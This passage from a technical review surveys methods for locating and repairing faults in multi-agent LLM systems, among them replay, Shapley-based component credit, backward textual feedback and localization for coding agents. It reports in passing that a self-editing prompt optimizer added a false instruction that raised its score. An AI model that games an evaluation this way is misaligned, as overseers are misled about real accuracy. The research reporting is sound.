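The editor can learn more by testing several steps. If the router makes the right choice and the searcher, writer and checker then work correctly in every continuation, those three probably need no repair for this kind of question. This is a reason to test early suspects first. But early replays are noisier because they repeat more of the run. In ReplayRCA, the controls succeeded 19% of the time when models chose a step in the first quarter of a run and 2% of the time when they chose one in the third. The editor may therefore need more than five continuations to be confident about an early step.

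### Restoring the run and paying for replay

All of these tests rely on the restored run being in the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random. They saved 24 states, restored five copies of each and had every copy follow a fixed list of actions, without a language model. The five copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

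The saved states had left out the random number generator's current position. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that too, all 24 matched. Comparing restored copies with each other would have missed the error, so a replay system also has to compare an unchanged replay with the original run. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, DoVer, CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay don't report how often such a comparison succeeds. The mismatches didn't change any run's final result in their experiment, but the researchers didn't test whether a language model would have behaved differently.

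Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found a similar problem in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. They replayed the recorded actions of 71 failed runs. With the settings they could reconstruct, 42 replays matched the original runs in printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random numbers before each action, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches that the reset removed were differences in the text of login tokens. When they ignored printed output, 66 replays matched without the reset and 70 with it.

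Two replays could pass all these checks and still be in different states. In one pair, all the checked outputs and databases matched, but an identical password-reset request then stored different data in each, again because of the hidden random numbers. It is still unknown whether such differences affect the outcome of a repair.

Actions outside the computer system are harder to undo. The shop can restore its messages and files, but it can't take back an email that a customer has read. If a request created a database entry, SymTrace can replay the recorded response but doesn't create the entry again, so a later agent may look for it and find nothing. Shah avoids this problem with imitation tools, and Canale and Soulis avoid it with a simulated business. Ma and colleagues could not replay the published Who&When logs because these contain only the agents' messages. They had to rerun the tasks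 with a version of the team that saved its state at every step, and they report that adding this feature took considerable work.

Replay also takes far more computation than reading a trace. A controlled test with five continuations of each kind needs ten partial runs for one suspected step. Testing every step of a 66-step run this way would take 660. Canale and Soulis used 6,258 continuations and 66,074 model calls across their whole project, including a second experiment and several pilots. CausalFlow was cheaper, at roughly 5 to 15 cents per successful repair, but its tasks were shorter and it often predicted the outcome instead of running anything.

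An editor can save money by reading the trace first and replaying only the steps that seem likely to have caused the failure. The self-editing system in *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses replay only when comparing successful and failed runs leaves the cause unclear. It then samples the agent's response with the original information and with modified information, instead of running the whole task again. In the shop, a developer could give the writer the archived page ten times and the current page ten times, and compare the deadlines it writes. This would show that the writer copies whatever page it gets, but finding out why it got the archived page would take another test of an earlier step.

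## From the faulty step to the component to edit

Suppose replay has confirmed the diagnosis in the headphones run, and the developer knows that the reply went wrong when the router chose the archive. That choice is over, so an editor has to change something that later runs will use. It could rewrite the rule about the archive, delete the page that allows 60 days, mark that page as outdated, or tell the writer to check the date of every page it uses. The diagnosis "the router, at step 1" is compatible with all four edits, but they aren't equally good. Deleting the page, for example, would leave the shop unable to look up the terms of an old order.

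An editor also needs to know which part of an agent to change. The writer and the searcher worked correctly with what they received, and the router followed its instructions, but one rule in those instructions is wrong. An editor who knew only that the router was at fault could rewrite the rest of its prompt and leave that rule unchanged.

An editor can avoid blaming the writer by judging each agent only on what it received and produced. *CEPO* (2026), a method for improving the prompts of agent teams, gives its editor this instruction. Following it would clear the searcher and the writer, but it might also clear the router, because nothing in the router's input or output shows that the archive is out of date.

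*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) instead gives the editor of a coding agent a lookup table that matches kinds of failure with components. The table recommends more concise memory if the agent runs out of budget, and more verification if the agent makes the wrong fix. The table is only advice, and the editor judges the cause itself. In the shop, an editor who followed the table after a wrong answer would probably change the checker's prompt, which is the wrong place to edit.

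### Measuring what each replacement does

*DAAF* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the components and measures what happens when they change. The method needs a registry, a list of components that an editor may replace. Each entry has an identifier, a version, a location in the system and at least one replacement, prepared and checked in advance. The registry has five types of component: routing and iteration rules, runtime settings, knowledge, prompts and reusable procedures. The shop's registry might pair the archive rule with a version that points to the current policies, and the writer's prompt with a version that requires a date check.

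During training, the system reruns tasks with different sets of replacements in place. Each rerun starts from the beginning of the task, because a changed component could affect the agent's first action. Let R(S) be the success rate after replacing the components in the set S. For a component c, let P be the set of components replaced before c in some order π. The effect of replacing c is

φ(c) = average over all orders π of [ R(P ∪ {c}) − R(P) ]

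Shah used the Shapley value to divide responsibility between errors, and this applies it to edits. The effect is positive when the replacement tends to help and negative when it tends to do harm.

In the reply with the wrong deadline and the wrong address, suppose the address comes from an outdated line in the writer's prompt. Replacing only the routing rule or only the writer's prompt then produces no gain, so the gain from each replacement depends on which is made first.

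| Order of replacement | Gain from the routing rule | Gain from the writer's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Routing rule first | 0 | 1 |
| Writer's prompt first | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Testing one edit at a time would have given both components a score of zero. The average shows that both matter, but not that the team needs both edits. If either edit were enough by itself, whichever came first would gain 1 and the other 0, so the averages would again be 0.5 each. DAAF's main version makes at most one edit per diagnosis. That edit would fail if the team needed both, but succeed if either were enough.

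Five components can be replaced in 120 orders, so Yuan and colleagues sampled two orders for each task. Each order takes six runs, from no replacements to all five, and they repeated every run once, for a total of 24 runs per task and 5,280 over 220 training tasks. Each estimated effect is therefore an average of only four differences, which makes it rough for any single task.

A small model with 6,757 parameters is then trained to predict these effects. Its input describes the customer's request, the visible part of the run, the component and the proposed replacement. Once trained, it can diagnose a run without reruns. A separate detector first determines whether the run needs an edit, and if it does, the model selects the component with the largest predicted gain.

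### DAAF's results

Yuan and colleagues tested DAAF on 114 new tasks from τ²-bench, in which an agent handles technical support for a simulated telecom customer. The unchanged agent failed 83 of them. To find out which edits were correct, they tried each of the five replacements on three matched runs and accepted those that consistently turned failure into success. They settled borderline cases by inspecting the runs without seeing any method's answer.

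For comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna read the full trace and a description of the five components, then chose one to replace.

| Method | Correct component chosen | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun with no edit | Not applicable | 12.05% |
| Random choice | 37.35% | Not tested |
| Model reading the trace | 40.96% | 35.74% |
| DAAF | 80.72% | 62.65% |

The model that read the trace chose a correct component for 34 of the 83 failures, and random choice would have been right for 31. Its edits still recovered almost three times as many failures as a plain rerun, so a poor choice among prepared improvements can be better than no edit. DAAF recovered many more. When the researchers kept its detector but left out the training on replacement effects, recovery fell to 4.42%, below the rate for a plain rerun, which shows that recognizing a failed run is not enough to choose a repair.

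The test may have been easier than it looks, because one of the five replacements had a much larger effect than the others. In the training reruns, replacing a support manual with a step-by-step workflow was enough by itself to change the outcome 52.20% of the time, while none of the other four replacements did so more than 1.25% of the time. Always choosing the support workflow might therefore score well, as always naming the last step did on the older τ-bench tasks. Yuan and colleagues didn't test that rule, so it is hard to know how much DAAF learned about individual failures.

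The labels are also a little puzzling. A random choice is right 37.35% of the time, so on average nearly two of the five replacements must count as correct. That doesn't fit easily with the finding that four of them had almost no effect alone in training. The recovery rates don't depend on these labels, so they are more trustworthy than the component scores.

DAAF can only choose among replacements that already exist. In the shop, it could pick the routing rule only if somebody had registered that rule along with a better version, and that person would probably have noticed the fault already. The experiment also covers only one domain. Its five components were two prompts, the support procedure, the policy document and a setting that lets the agent call several tools at once, so it didn't test a routing rule.

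### Edits that depend on each other

Replacing one component of the original system changed the outcome in 11.36% of the training comparisons. When the system already contained other replacements, adding one changed the outcome in 31.02%. Replacing any of the four components that had almost no effect alone then changed the outcome 21 to 31% of the time. Yuan and colleagues found 515 task-component pairs in which the replacement had an effect in at least one comparison, and testing replacements one at a time would have revealed only 59 of them.

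Some of this difference could be due to chance. A system that nearly always fails a task will nearly always give the same result when rerun, but one that succeeds 80% of the time will give different results in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs of independent runs. Once the support workflow makes a task solvable, later replacements may therefore seem to affect the result when the variation is only random. The researchers matched random seeds where they could, but they don't report how often two runs of the same partly edited system gave different results.

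Better evidence comes from adding a second edit on the test tasks. Yuan and colleagues used the training reruns to predict which replacement would help most once the support workflow was in place. They predicted it would be a new instruction telling the agent to diagnose problems in a set order and have the customer confirm each step. Adding this instruction to DAAF's first repair raised recovery from 62.65% to 81.53%, a gain of 18.88 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.84 to 26.91). The other three candidates changed recovery by two points or less, and their confidence intervals all included zero. When used alone in training, the new instruction had changed the outcome only 0.53% of the time.

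Components don't always interact this strongly. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested a single agent with every on/off combination of five parts: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On questions that require combining facts, the sum of the parts' separate effects explained 91.6% of the variance in scores across the 32 combinations. Adding an interaction term for every pair of parts made predictions less accurate for combinations left out of the fit.

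Most of that good fit may come from tool use, which had by far the largest effect, with an average score of 0.204 with tools and 0.043 without them. The smaller effects varied with the task and the model, and some components that lowered the score in one combination raised it in another. Adding reflection to tool use lowered a small Llama model's question-answering score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised a larger one's from 0.369 to 0.441. Testing each component separately may reveal a dominant one, but it won't reliably show which of the minor ones to change.

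Two edits can also create a fault that neither would cause alone. In an example from *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026), an edit to an agent's prompt adds Bob to a group of authorized people, and an edit to its memory adds a bank account that the group may use. Together, the edits give Bob access to the account, but each would pass if tested alone against the original system.

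### Passing criticism backwards

DAAF's reruns take a lot of computation, so many prompt editors instead have a model reason about which component caused the failure. TextGrad treats the workflow as a network and imitates how neural networks are trained. A model criticizes the final answer, turns that criticism into feedback for the component that produced the answer, and then works backward, writing feedback for each earlier component. Each component's prompt can then be revised using its feedback.

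Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TextResNet*, describe three ways in which this goes wrong. All of them could happen in the shop:

- The feedback becomes too general on its way back. The writer gets "the deadline should be 30 days", but the router gets only "be more accurate", and its rule stays as it is.
- A later component has to make up for an earlier fault. The editor tells the writer to correct deadlines, although the writer has no other source for them.
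- Criticism of a later mistake spreads to components that worked. The writer gives the wrong address, and the editor rewrites the searcher's prompt.

TextResNet tries to separate these cases. Each component appends its contribution to a shared record, so the original inputs remain available. A model then divides the feedback for each component into a local part, which the component could have acted on, and an upstream part, which concerns its input. If the problem is purely local, earlier components receive a signal that their output was fine. If it is purely upstream, the feedback goes to earlier components and the current prompt stays unchanged. The system is also more likely to edit components that have collected many local criticisms.

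Huang and colleagues tested TextResNet with a five-component workflow on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. Its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 46.23. TextGrad scored 24.86, below the 33.92 of a baseline with no prompt optimization. TextResNet's advantage was much smaller on three other benchmarks, between 0.4 and 3.4 points. DSPy, which searches for good prompts without passing criticism backwards, scored 44.90 on HotpotQA, so careful attribution wasn't the only way to do well.

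Only part of the improvement over TextGrad came from better attribution. Keeping the inputs available added 7.29 points, dividing the feedback added 4.54, and routing it added 1.02. The largest gain, 8.52 points, came from choosing which component to edit by the number of local criticisms, though the system couldn't tell which criticisms were local without dividing the feedback.

Huang and colleagues also tested the attribution directly by shuffling the first component's outputs among different questions, so that the last component received material unrelated to its question. The system correctly classified the error as upstream in 96% of cases. The shop's outdated page would be harder to recognize as the source of the error, because it is relevant to the question and looks like a real policy. Recognizing it would require knowing that the right answer is 30 days. Even then, "upstream" only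 means that the error came from some earlier component, and the system must also correctly classify the error as upstream at the searcher before the feedback reaches the router.

Another approach passes back an example of what each component should have produced. *Graph-based Target Back-Propagation for Context Adaptation in Multi-LLM Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the correct final answer. A model rewrites the last component's input, changing it as little as possible, so that it would have led the component to that answer. The rewritten input becomes the target for the components that supplied the original. In the shop, the writer's target is a reply that says 30 days, so the searcher's target is a page that says 30 days. Comparing this target with the real page shows what was wrong more precisely than general criticism would.

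The model may still set an impossible target by inventing a page that the searcher could never have found. Zhu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on three benchmarks, but they limit their study to workflows with one layer of components feeding a final one. The shop's chain is longer, so a mistake in one component's target would affect the targets for all earlier components.

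These methods edit prompts without first testing whether a changed output would have made the run succeed. Adding such tests does not necessarily make editing slower. *AgentGrad* (2026), which uses interventions to guide its edits, averaged 136 minutes across five benchmarks, and the next-fastest method took 2.5 times as long.

### When equal credit works better

Careful credit assignment can also do worse than giving every component the same credit. *AEL* (Xu, Han et al., 2026) studied an agent that divides an investment among ten stocks. Its three modules are a planner, a set of tools and a memory. After each episode, the system turns the result into a reward that influences its later choices.

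The simplest method is uniform credit, in which every module receives a reward based on the same overall result. Xu and colleagues compared it with a weighted blend of three others:

- Trace-based credit, with a weight of 0.2, checks how well each module did its own job, such as how often a tool predicted the right direction.
- Removal-based credit, with a weight of 0.3, is the result with the module minus the result after replacing it with a default.
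- Shapley credit, with a weight of 0.5, uses all eight combinations of the three modules.

They also tried having a language model assign the credit. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its volatility. Uniform credit had a ratio of 2.13, the blend 1.04 and the language model 1.49. The paper gives different figures for the alternatives elsewhere, partly because the researchers fixed errors in the credit code, but uniform credit always scores highest.

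Xu and colleagues tested removal-based and Shapley credit only as parts of the blend, so the experiment doesn't show that either is bad on its own. The experiment also required little choice between modules, because in the main version the planner and tools were fixed and the system learned only how to use its memory. Uniform credit therefore meant learning from the plain result, while the alternatives mixed in noisy estimates of how much the memory had contributed.

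That noise probably explains the difference from DAAF. A stock portfolio can do badly in an episode for reasons unrelated to the agent, and Xu and colleagues had only 208 episodes, 28 of them for testing. DAAF learned from 5,280 controlled runs with a programmed check of success or failure. When a team has few failures and an unreliable measure of success, detailed credit scores can make its editor overconfident about where to make a change. Making more modules adjustable didn't help in *AEL* either. The ratio fell to 0.43 when the system also selected individual tools, and to 0.41 when it could write new planners.

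### Faults that no prompt edit can reach

All of these prompt editors assume that a change of wording would help, but the fault is often not in the prompt. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system for a support assistant at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, which runs supercomputers for researchers. The system assigns each of the assistant's replies to one of seven outcomes, only one of which calls for a change to the prompt.

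| Outcome | Evidence | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A tool or service failed | Platform team |
| Prompt | The answer is about the wrong facility or system, or the assistant didn't ask for a critical detail | Owners of the prompt |
| Retrieval | The assistant didn't retrieve enough information, but the documents contain it | Retrieval team |
| Knowledge | The documents don't contain the information | Documentation writers |
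| Model | The assistant had enough information but still gave a bad answer | Team that runs the model |
| No failure | The assistant had enough information, and its answer was correct and faithful to it | Nobody |
| Unknown | The evidence doesn't support any of the other outcomes | Human reviewers |

The system applies 28 rules in a fixed order, and the first one that matches determines the outcome. Rules about broken tools come first, so that an outage doesn't count as a bad answer by the model. The checks that can lead to the prompt outcome come next, followed by two tests of whether the assistant had the information it needed.

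One test checks whether the passages the assistant retrieved were sufficient, and the other searches the whole document collection with additional queries. If the passages were insufficient but the collection has the answer, the fault is in retrieval. If neither has it, somebody needs to write a new page. The judge of the passages never sees the assistant's answer, because a bad answer could make good passages look inadequate. The system checks the model for faults only if the passages were sufficient. Without this order, it would attribute many retrieval failures to the model, since an assistant with poor information usually gives a poor answer.

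The distinction changes which repair is needed. Jiang and colleagues found that 76% of the facts the assistant needed but hadn't retrieved were already in the documents, so writing new pages would have been the wrong repair for most of these gaps.

The shop's failure could still mislead such a system. The archived page seems to answer the question, so a judge that didn't notice its age would call it sufficient. The writer's reply agrees with the page but is wrong, and the rules assign that combination to the model. The shop might then pay for a better model that would copy the same 60 days from the page.

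Jiang and colleagues applied the system to 2,174 replies from real support sessions. After they revised its rules and judges, the share of replies with an unknown cause fell from 41.4% to 14.2%, mainly because the test of the retrieved passages now gave a verdict in many cases where it previously hadn't. Agreement with experts rose from 108 to 123 of 150 replies, and from 35 to 40 of the 52 replies set aside for evaluation. The gain on those 52 is hard to distinguish from chance, because rewording a prompt without changing its meaning altered 9 of 171 diagnoses in one trial and 11 in another. About two-thirds of the 150 replies had a label from only one expert.

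The researchers then tried two repairs. The assistant often asked for clarification when it already had enough information, which the system had diagnosed as a prompt fault. On 288 questions, a revised prompt reduced the number of replies with a clarifying question from 128 to 101 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 68 to 37 with GPT-5.6, compared with a rerun using the original prompt. But replies that failed to ask for a missing detail rose from 4 to 9 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 17 to 24 with GPT-5.6.

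For a knowledge fault, Jiang and colleagues wrote a page about AI coding assistants and gave it directly to the model. The share of relevant facts that its answers used rose from 7.0% to 20.2%, but was 6.0% with an unrelated page of the same length. This supports the diagnosis that the information was missing, but it doesn't show that the assistant would have found the page by itself. They haven't tested repairs for the other three kinds of failure, and neither of the two repairs they tested had gone into the live system.

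Other failures have causes outside the team. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) has a category for requests that none of the agent's tools can carry out, such as listening to a recording, and it separates mistaken tool calls from network problems and login barriers. In *LiveAgentBench* (2026), some agents planned a task correctly but failed because a website had shut down or a tool couldn't read a video. An editor that responds to such failures by adding instructions to the prompt will not make these tasks possible.

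The evaluator can be at fault too, and none of AskALCF's seven outcomes covers that. At the computing facility, 18% of the support tickets marked complete were unresolved, so a team that used this status to measure success would have learned from many false passes. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined programs that a model had written to test agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14 of 40 failed to run, nine of them because they didn't fit one default setting in a testing library. Changing that setting made the nine work.

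A fault in the evaluator is easier to miss when it doesn't cause a crash. If the shop's answer key still listed the old limit of 60 days, the evaluator would run normally and mark every correct reply as a failure. The trace would show that the router, searcher, writer and checker had all worked correctly, and the component to edit would be the answer key.

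## Whether better localization leads to better repair

Most work on fault localization assumes that an editor with a more accurate diagnosis will make a better repair. Qi and colleagues want future attribution methods to improve repair in practice as well as give accurate answers. To test the assumption, researchers must give the same editor more and less accurate diagnoses and count its successful repairs in each case.

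The largest test of this kind used coding agents, which repair ordinary software rather than their own prompts or tools. Localization and repair are easier to evaluate in software because test suites show whether a repair worked, and the developers' fix shows at least one place where a repair was possible.

### Giving coding agents a location

Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, reviewed twelve recent localization methods for code. Only two of the original papers had tested the method with an agent that searches the code for itself, and six had no repair test. Shi and colleagues then tested six methods with three models. They ran the three methods that start from a written bug report on 500 Python issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and the three that start from a failing test on 854 Java bugs from Defects4J.

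The agent tried to repair each bug once without help and once with each method's list of suspicious locations in its prompt. Either way, it could search and edit any part of the code. Over 16,248 attempts, adding a list lowered the success rate in 17 of the 18 combinations of method and model. The changes ranged from −4.45 to +0.40 percentage points.

None of the 18 changes was significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, so the lists may have done no harm. The combinations also aren't independent, because three methods share each set of unaided runs. But the results make a general benefit unlikely.

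The agents gained little because they were already good at searching. In 88.6 to 99.4% of runs without a list, they opened a file that needed changing. GPT-5.6 Luna reached one after an average of 1.6 steps on the Python issues. With a list, the agents reached such a file 0.1 to 2 steps sooner.

The methods were also most accurate on the bugs that the agent was most likely to repair without help. AutoFL, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked a correct location first for 538 of the Java bugs, and the unaided agent repaired 79.2% of those. The unaided agent repaired only 63.0% of the bugs for which AutoFL found no correct location.

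When a method ranked a correct location first, the success rate changed by at most 2.6 points in either direction. Wrong lists could lower it by more. On 106 Python issues for which OrcaLoca found no correct location, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 60.4% to 48.1%. Agents often started with the suggested files even when all of them were wrong, though in most combinations they later found a correct file in more than half of those runs.

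When the agent read a list, it used fewer tokens during the repair in 16 of the 18 combinations, but producing the list also took tokens, and total token use rose in 13.

### Perfect locations and causes

These results could mean that the methods weren't accurate enough, so Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna correct information taken from the developers' fixes. The table shows the share of bugs it repaired on four sets of tasks. In the second set, a model had rewritten the Python issues to remove clues about where the fault was.

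| Information given | Python issues | Same issues, location clues removed | Issues with images | Larger bugs, mostly in several files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 68.4% | 33.3% | 50.2% |
| Correct file | 74.2% | 72.4% | 34.6% | 52.0% |
| Correct function or other code element | 76.2% | 73.0% | 35.2% | 53.8% |
| Cause of the bug | 77.8% | 75.4% | 40.0% | 52.9% |
| Code element and cause | 80.0% | 81.4% | 42.1% | 52.9% |

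Even a perfect location added only 0.8 to 4.6 points. Providing the correct file added 4.0 points when the issue contained no location clues and 0.8 when it contained them. The largest token saving from providing a location, 39.2%, was also on issues without clues. That figure excludes the tokens needed to find the location, which the researchers already had.

Describing the cause of a bug helped more than giving its location on three of the four sets. Providing both added 13.0 points on the issues without clues. On the larger bugs, providing both helped no more than the location alone. The descriptions may be more helpful than a real diagnosis would be, because the model that wrote them had seen the correct fix. Its instructions ruled out repair advice, but a precise description of a bug often makes the repair obvious.

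A bug may also be fixable in more than one place. When a model successfully repaired the same bug at least twice, its repairs changed different lines in 39.3% of the Python cases and 44.7% of the Java cases. A localization score based on the developers' fix would count some workable locations as mistakes.

### Adding an explanation

The best evidence in favor of localization for code comes from *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), whose method supplies more than a location. A model searches the code and writes a short report on each suspect location, including the root cause and an idea for a solution. When five repair models in two agent systems received these reports, again on SWE-bench Verified, the success rate rose by an average of 4.39 points over the ten combinations.

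Agents given reports about a different bug succeeded about as often as unaided agents, so the gain came from the content of the diagnosis and not from the extra text. Most of the gain went to the weaker agents. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which found a correct file by itself only 56% of the time, gained 8 to 12 points, while MiniMax-M2.5 lost 4 to 5 points.

The accuracy of the reports also affected repair. SHERLOC's reports named a correct file for 88% of the bugs. When a smaller model wrote the reports, the figure fell to 79%, and these reports helped Qwen3-Coder-Next less and no longer helped Qwen3-Coder-30B. Tamoyan and colleagues also had another model grade each report against the correct fix. In one combination, good reports raised the success rate from 74.8% to 80.4%, while poor ones lowered it from 38.5% to 31.3%, so an editor that can't tell good reports from poor ones loses part of the benefit.

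When the researchers removed one part of the report at a time, removing the solution idea caused the largest loss. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, found something similar in 50 small text games. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a program rejected the plan if any command was impossible. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B won 28% of the games when the program returned only its usual error message, 36% when it also identified the failed command, and 72% when it added a list of the commands possible at that point. Llama-3.1-8B won 16%, 18% and 58% under the same three conditions.

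Such a list nearly gives away the answer, and the program could produce it only because the game defines which commands are possible. Nobody has a list of all the sensible routing rules for an agent team, so the editor has to come up with the repair itself, which seems harder than finding the error. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026), which tested models on mathematical tasks, found that they could partly locate errors but were much weaker at proposing a workable next step.

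### Repairing the failure the editor saw

In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He comes closer to self-repair, because the editor rewrites the agent's own instructions. The experiments measure whether an edit repairs the particular failure that prompted it more often than the agent's other failures, a property called directedness. Let F be the set of tasks that the agent failed before the edit, and let e be the failure that the editor saw. Y(t) is 1 if the edited agent succeeds at task t and 0 if it fails. For one edit,

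d = Y(e) − average of Y(t) over the other tasks in F

and directedness is the average of d over many edits. The experimenter draws e at random from F. If the evidence had no influence on the edits, they would repair the failure shown about as often as the others, and directedness would be close to zero.

High directedness doesn't make an edit useful. If the shop's editor sees the headphones failure and corrects the routing rule, it repairs all 18 failures that the rule caused, and d = 1 − 17/29, or about 0.41. If the editor instead tells the writer that headphones have a 30-day limit, that repairs only the headphones failure, and d = 1. If the routing rule had caused all 30 failures, correcting it would have given d = 0.

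The effect on the score also depends on breakage:

net change = (failures repaired − correct answers broken) / number of tasks

If the note about headphones makes the team miss two of the 70 questions it used to get right, the shop's score falls. The corrected rule could make the team miss 17 of them and still raise the score slightly.

In the first study, the small model Qwen3-4B answered 180 reasoning questions while following a short set of instructions. The study used two versions of the instructions, a sound one and one with three planted rules, two of which caused failures. The same model then acted as the editor, which received one failed question with the agent's response and the correct answer, wrote a diagnosis, and revised the instructions.

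| | Sound instructions | Instructions with planted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the edit | 79.4% | 53.3% |
| Repair rate for the failure shown | 51.9% | 60.7% |
| Repair rate for other failures | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Failures repaired by an average edit | About 10 of 37 | About 21 of 84 |
| Correct answers broken by an average edit | About 44 of 143 | About 11 of 96 |
| Average change in score | −19.0 points | +5.4 points |

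The edits were directed in both versions, but they raised the score only where many failures shared a cause that the editor could remove. When the instructions were sound, the editor had no bad rule to remove and usually rewrote everything, often changing a line that kept answers short and set their format. More than half of the broken answers were in the wrong format, had no final answer line or ran out of space. More lenient scoring reduced the loss to 9.8 points, so formatting accounts for about half of it.

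The editor could also find a faulty rule and draw the wrong conclusion about it. One planted rule had the agent write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the test required "5". The editor saw such a failure in 12 cases, and its diagnosis mentioned the rule in seven. In six of those seven, the editor wrote that the agent had disobeyed the rule, although the agent had followed it. None of the 12 edits removed the problem, and two made the rule stricter. A test that checked only whether the editor identified the rule involved would have counted all seven diagnoses as correct.

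The editor's instructions may have contributed, since they required it to keep the rules about the final answer's format. But when Rong He relaxed that requirement, only one of 11 edits fixed the rule.

### Confining the edit to the right place

Rong He's second study tested location and feedback separately. It divided the instructions into seven modules, one general and one for each type of question, and prevented the editor from changing the answer format. It scored every edit on 240 held-out questions. The only planted fault was a rule in the arithmetic module that rounded results to the nearest ten.

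Qwen3-4B repaired a failure 20 points more often when given feedback about that failure than when given feedback about another of the same type. For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant.

For the planted fault, a strange rounding rule in the arithmetic module, restricting edits to that module mattered more than giving relevant feedback. With an irrelevant failure as feedback, Qwen3-4B's edits repaired 65% of the held-out failures caused by the rule when it could change only that module. With the same feedback, they repaired 8% when it could rewrite all the instructions. The rule is probably easy to find when the only task is to improve a short arithmetic module, even without relevant feedback.

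The experimenter chose that module knowing which type of question the edit was meant to repair. When Qwen3-4B chose the module itself, it picked the one for the failed question's type 63% of the time. Its edits to the instructions with the planted rule then raised the held-out score by 7.7 points, compared with 3.6 for a full rewrite. Phi-4-mini showed no clear benefit from choosing a module, and its confined edits broke a larger share of correct answers than full rewrites did, by 2.4 points.

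In another part of the study, Qwen3-4B wrote short programs to answer questions about a simulated shop's orders, using a library of helper functions, some with planted bugs. Edits confined to the right function or to the agent's guide raised the held-out score by 11.2 points. Full rewrites raised it by 4.4 points, and about half of them changed nothing. Here the editor also needed relevant feedback. Confined edits repaired 90% of the held-out failures caused by a given bug when the editor had seen a failure from that bug, but only 26% when it had seen an unrelated failure.

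Confined edits also added 9.8 points to the score of the version of this agent without planted bugs. That version repeatedly made two mistakes of its own, passing dates in the wrong format and comparing dollars with cents. The gain is the study's best evidence that the benefit extends to natural faults, as long as they recur.

The advantage of a better first edit disappeared when the editor had more attempts. Rong He ran loops of eight edits on the reasoning questions, keeping each edit that didn't lower the score on a separate set of questions. When the starting instructions contained the rounding rule, full rewrites gained 14.5 points, edits to a chosen module gained 13.3, and GEPA, an established prompt optimizer, gained 14.4 with a similar budget. All three removed the rule. When the starting instructions were sound, none gained more than 0.6 points on average.

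These loops used one small model and one planted fault, and a full rewrite had eight chances to remove it. A team with many faults, or with tests too expensive to run eight times, could still benefit from locating faults correctly at the start. The editors in both studies also saw the correct answer to the failed question. Rong He detected no directedness in public logs of the much larger Darwin Gödel Machine.

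### Improvement from wrong feedback

A team's score can rise after an edit even if the diagnosis behind it was wrong. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt editors that, like TextGrad, pass criticism backwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic problems with invented operators, then improved its own prompt by comparing its answers with the correct ones. In some runs, the researchers replaced the correct answers with wrong ones.

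Melcer and colleagues found that wrong answers caused no significant loss on any of the three sets of questions, which suggests that the edits did not depend on an accurate account of each failure. Leaving the answers out did hurt results on the logic puzzles, at least when the system kept every new prompt without testing it first.

Their explanation is that the edits mostly add general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep the answer short, and rarely add a lesson from one question. The starting prompts were also very plain, which left room for general advice to help. More recently, *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt restricted the output to the final answer in a specified format, which turned near misses into exact matches.

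Melcer and colleagues also traced one successful instruction to a false diagnosis. In some of the logic puzzles, the clues don't settle whether a certain character is lying, so the right answer is "unknown". A model acting as critic marked down a correct "unknown", and the editor then added an instruction saying that the puzzles always have definite answers. The instruction was false, but it raised the score because the agent was usually wrong when it answered "unknown".

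The experiment could have missed moderate harm from wrong feedback. It had about a 79% chance of detecting a large difference with 30 runs per condition, but only a 12% chance with the five runs used for prompts that the system tested before keeping. It measured the overall score rather than the repair of particular failures, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that relevant feedback helped Qwen3-4B repair the failure it was given. But its results do mean that a higher score after a diagnosis is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right. A comparison with deliberately mismatched diagnoses, like the one in SHERLOC, is much more informative.

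### Matching the repair to the kind of failure

A diagnosis may be useful even if it only identifies the kind of repair a failure needs. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* with nearly 900,000 runs on nine benchmarks. They compared four models, several sets of written instructions called skills, and four versions of the harness, the software that runs the agent's tools and returns errors to it.

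The researchers labeled failures by their apparent cause and decided in advance which change should repair each kind. They then tried that change and the alternatives on the same tasks:

- For errors in carrying out a task, a richer harness did 9.6 points better than the average alternative.
- For missing knowledge or ability, a stronger model did 64.5 points better.
- For mistakes in following a procedure, a written skill did 3.8 points better, which is within the range of chance.

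A stronger model repaired the most failures of every kind, but using one replaces the agent instead of repairing it. Among changes that kept the same model, the richer harness repaired 33.5% of the execution errors, compared with 18.4% for the best alternative. The labels covered only 56.5% of the failures. The weak result for skills suggests that editing prompts may also work poorly, since a skill is the closest of these changes to a revised prompt.

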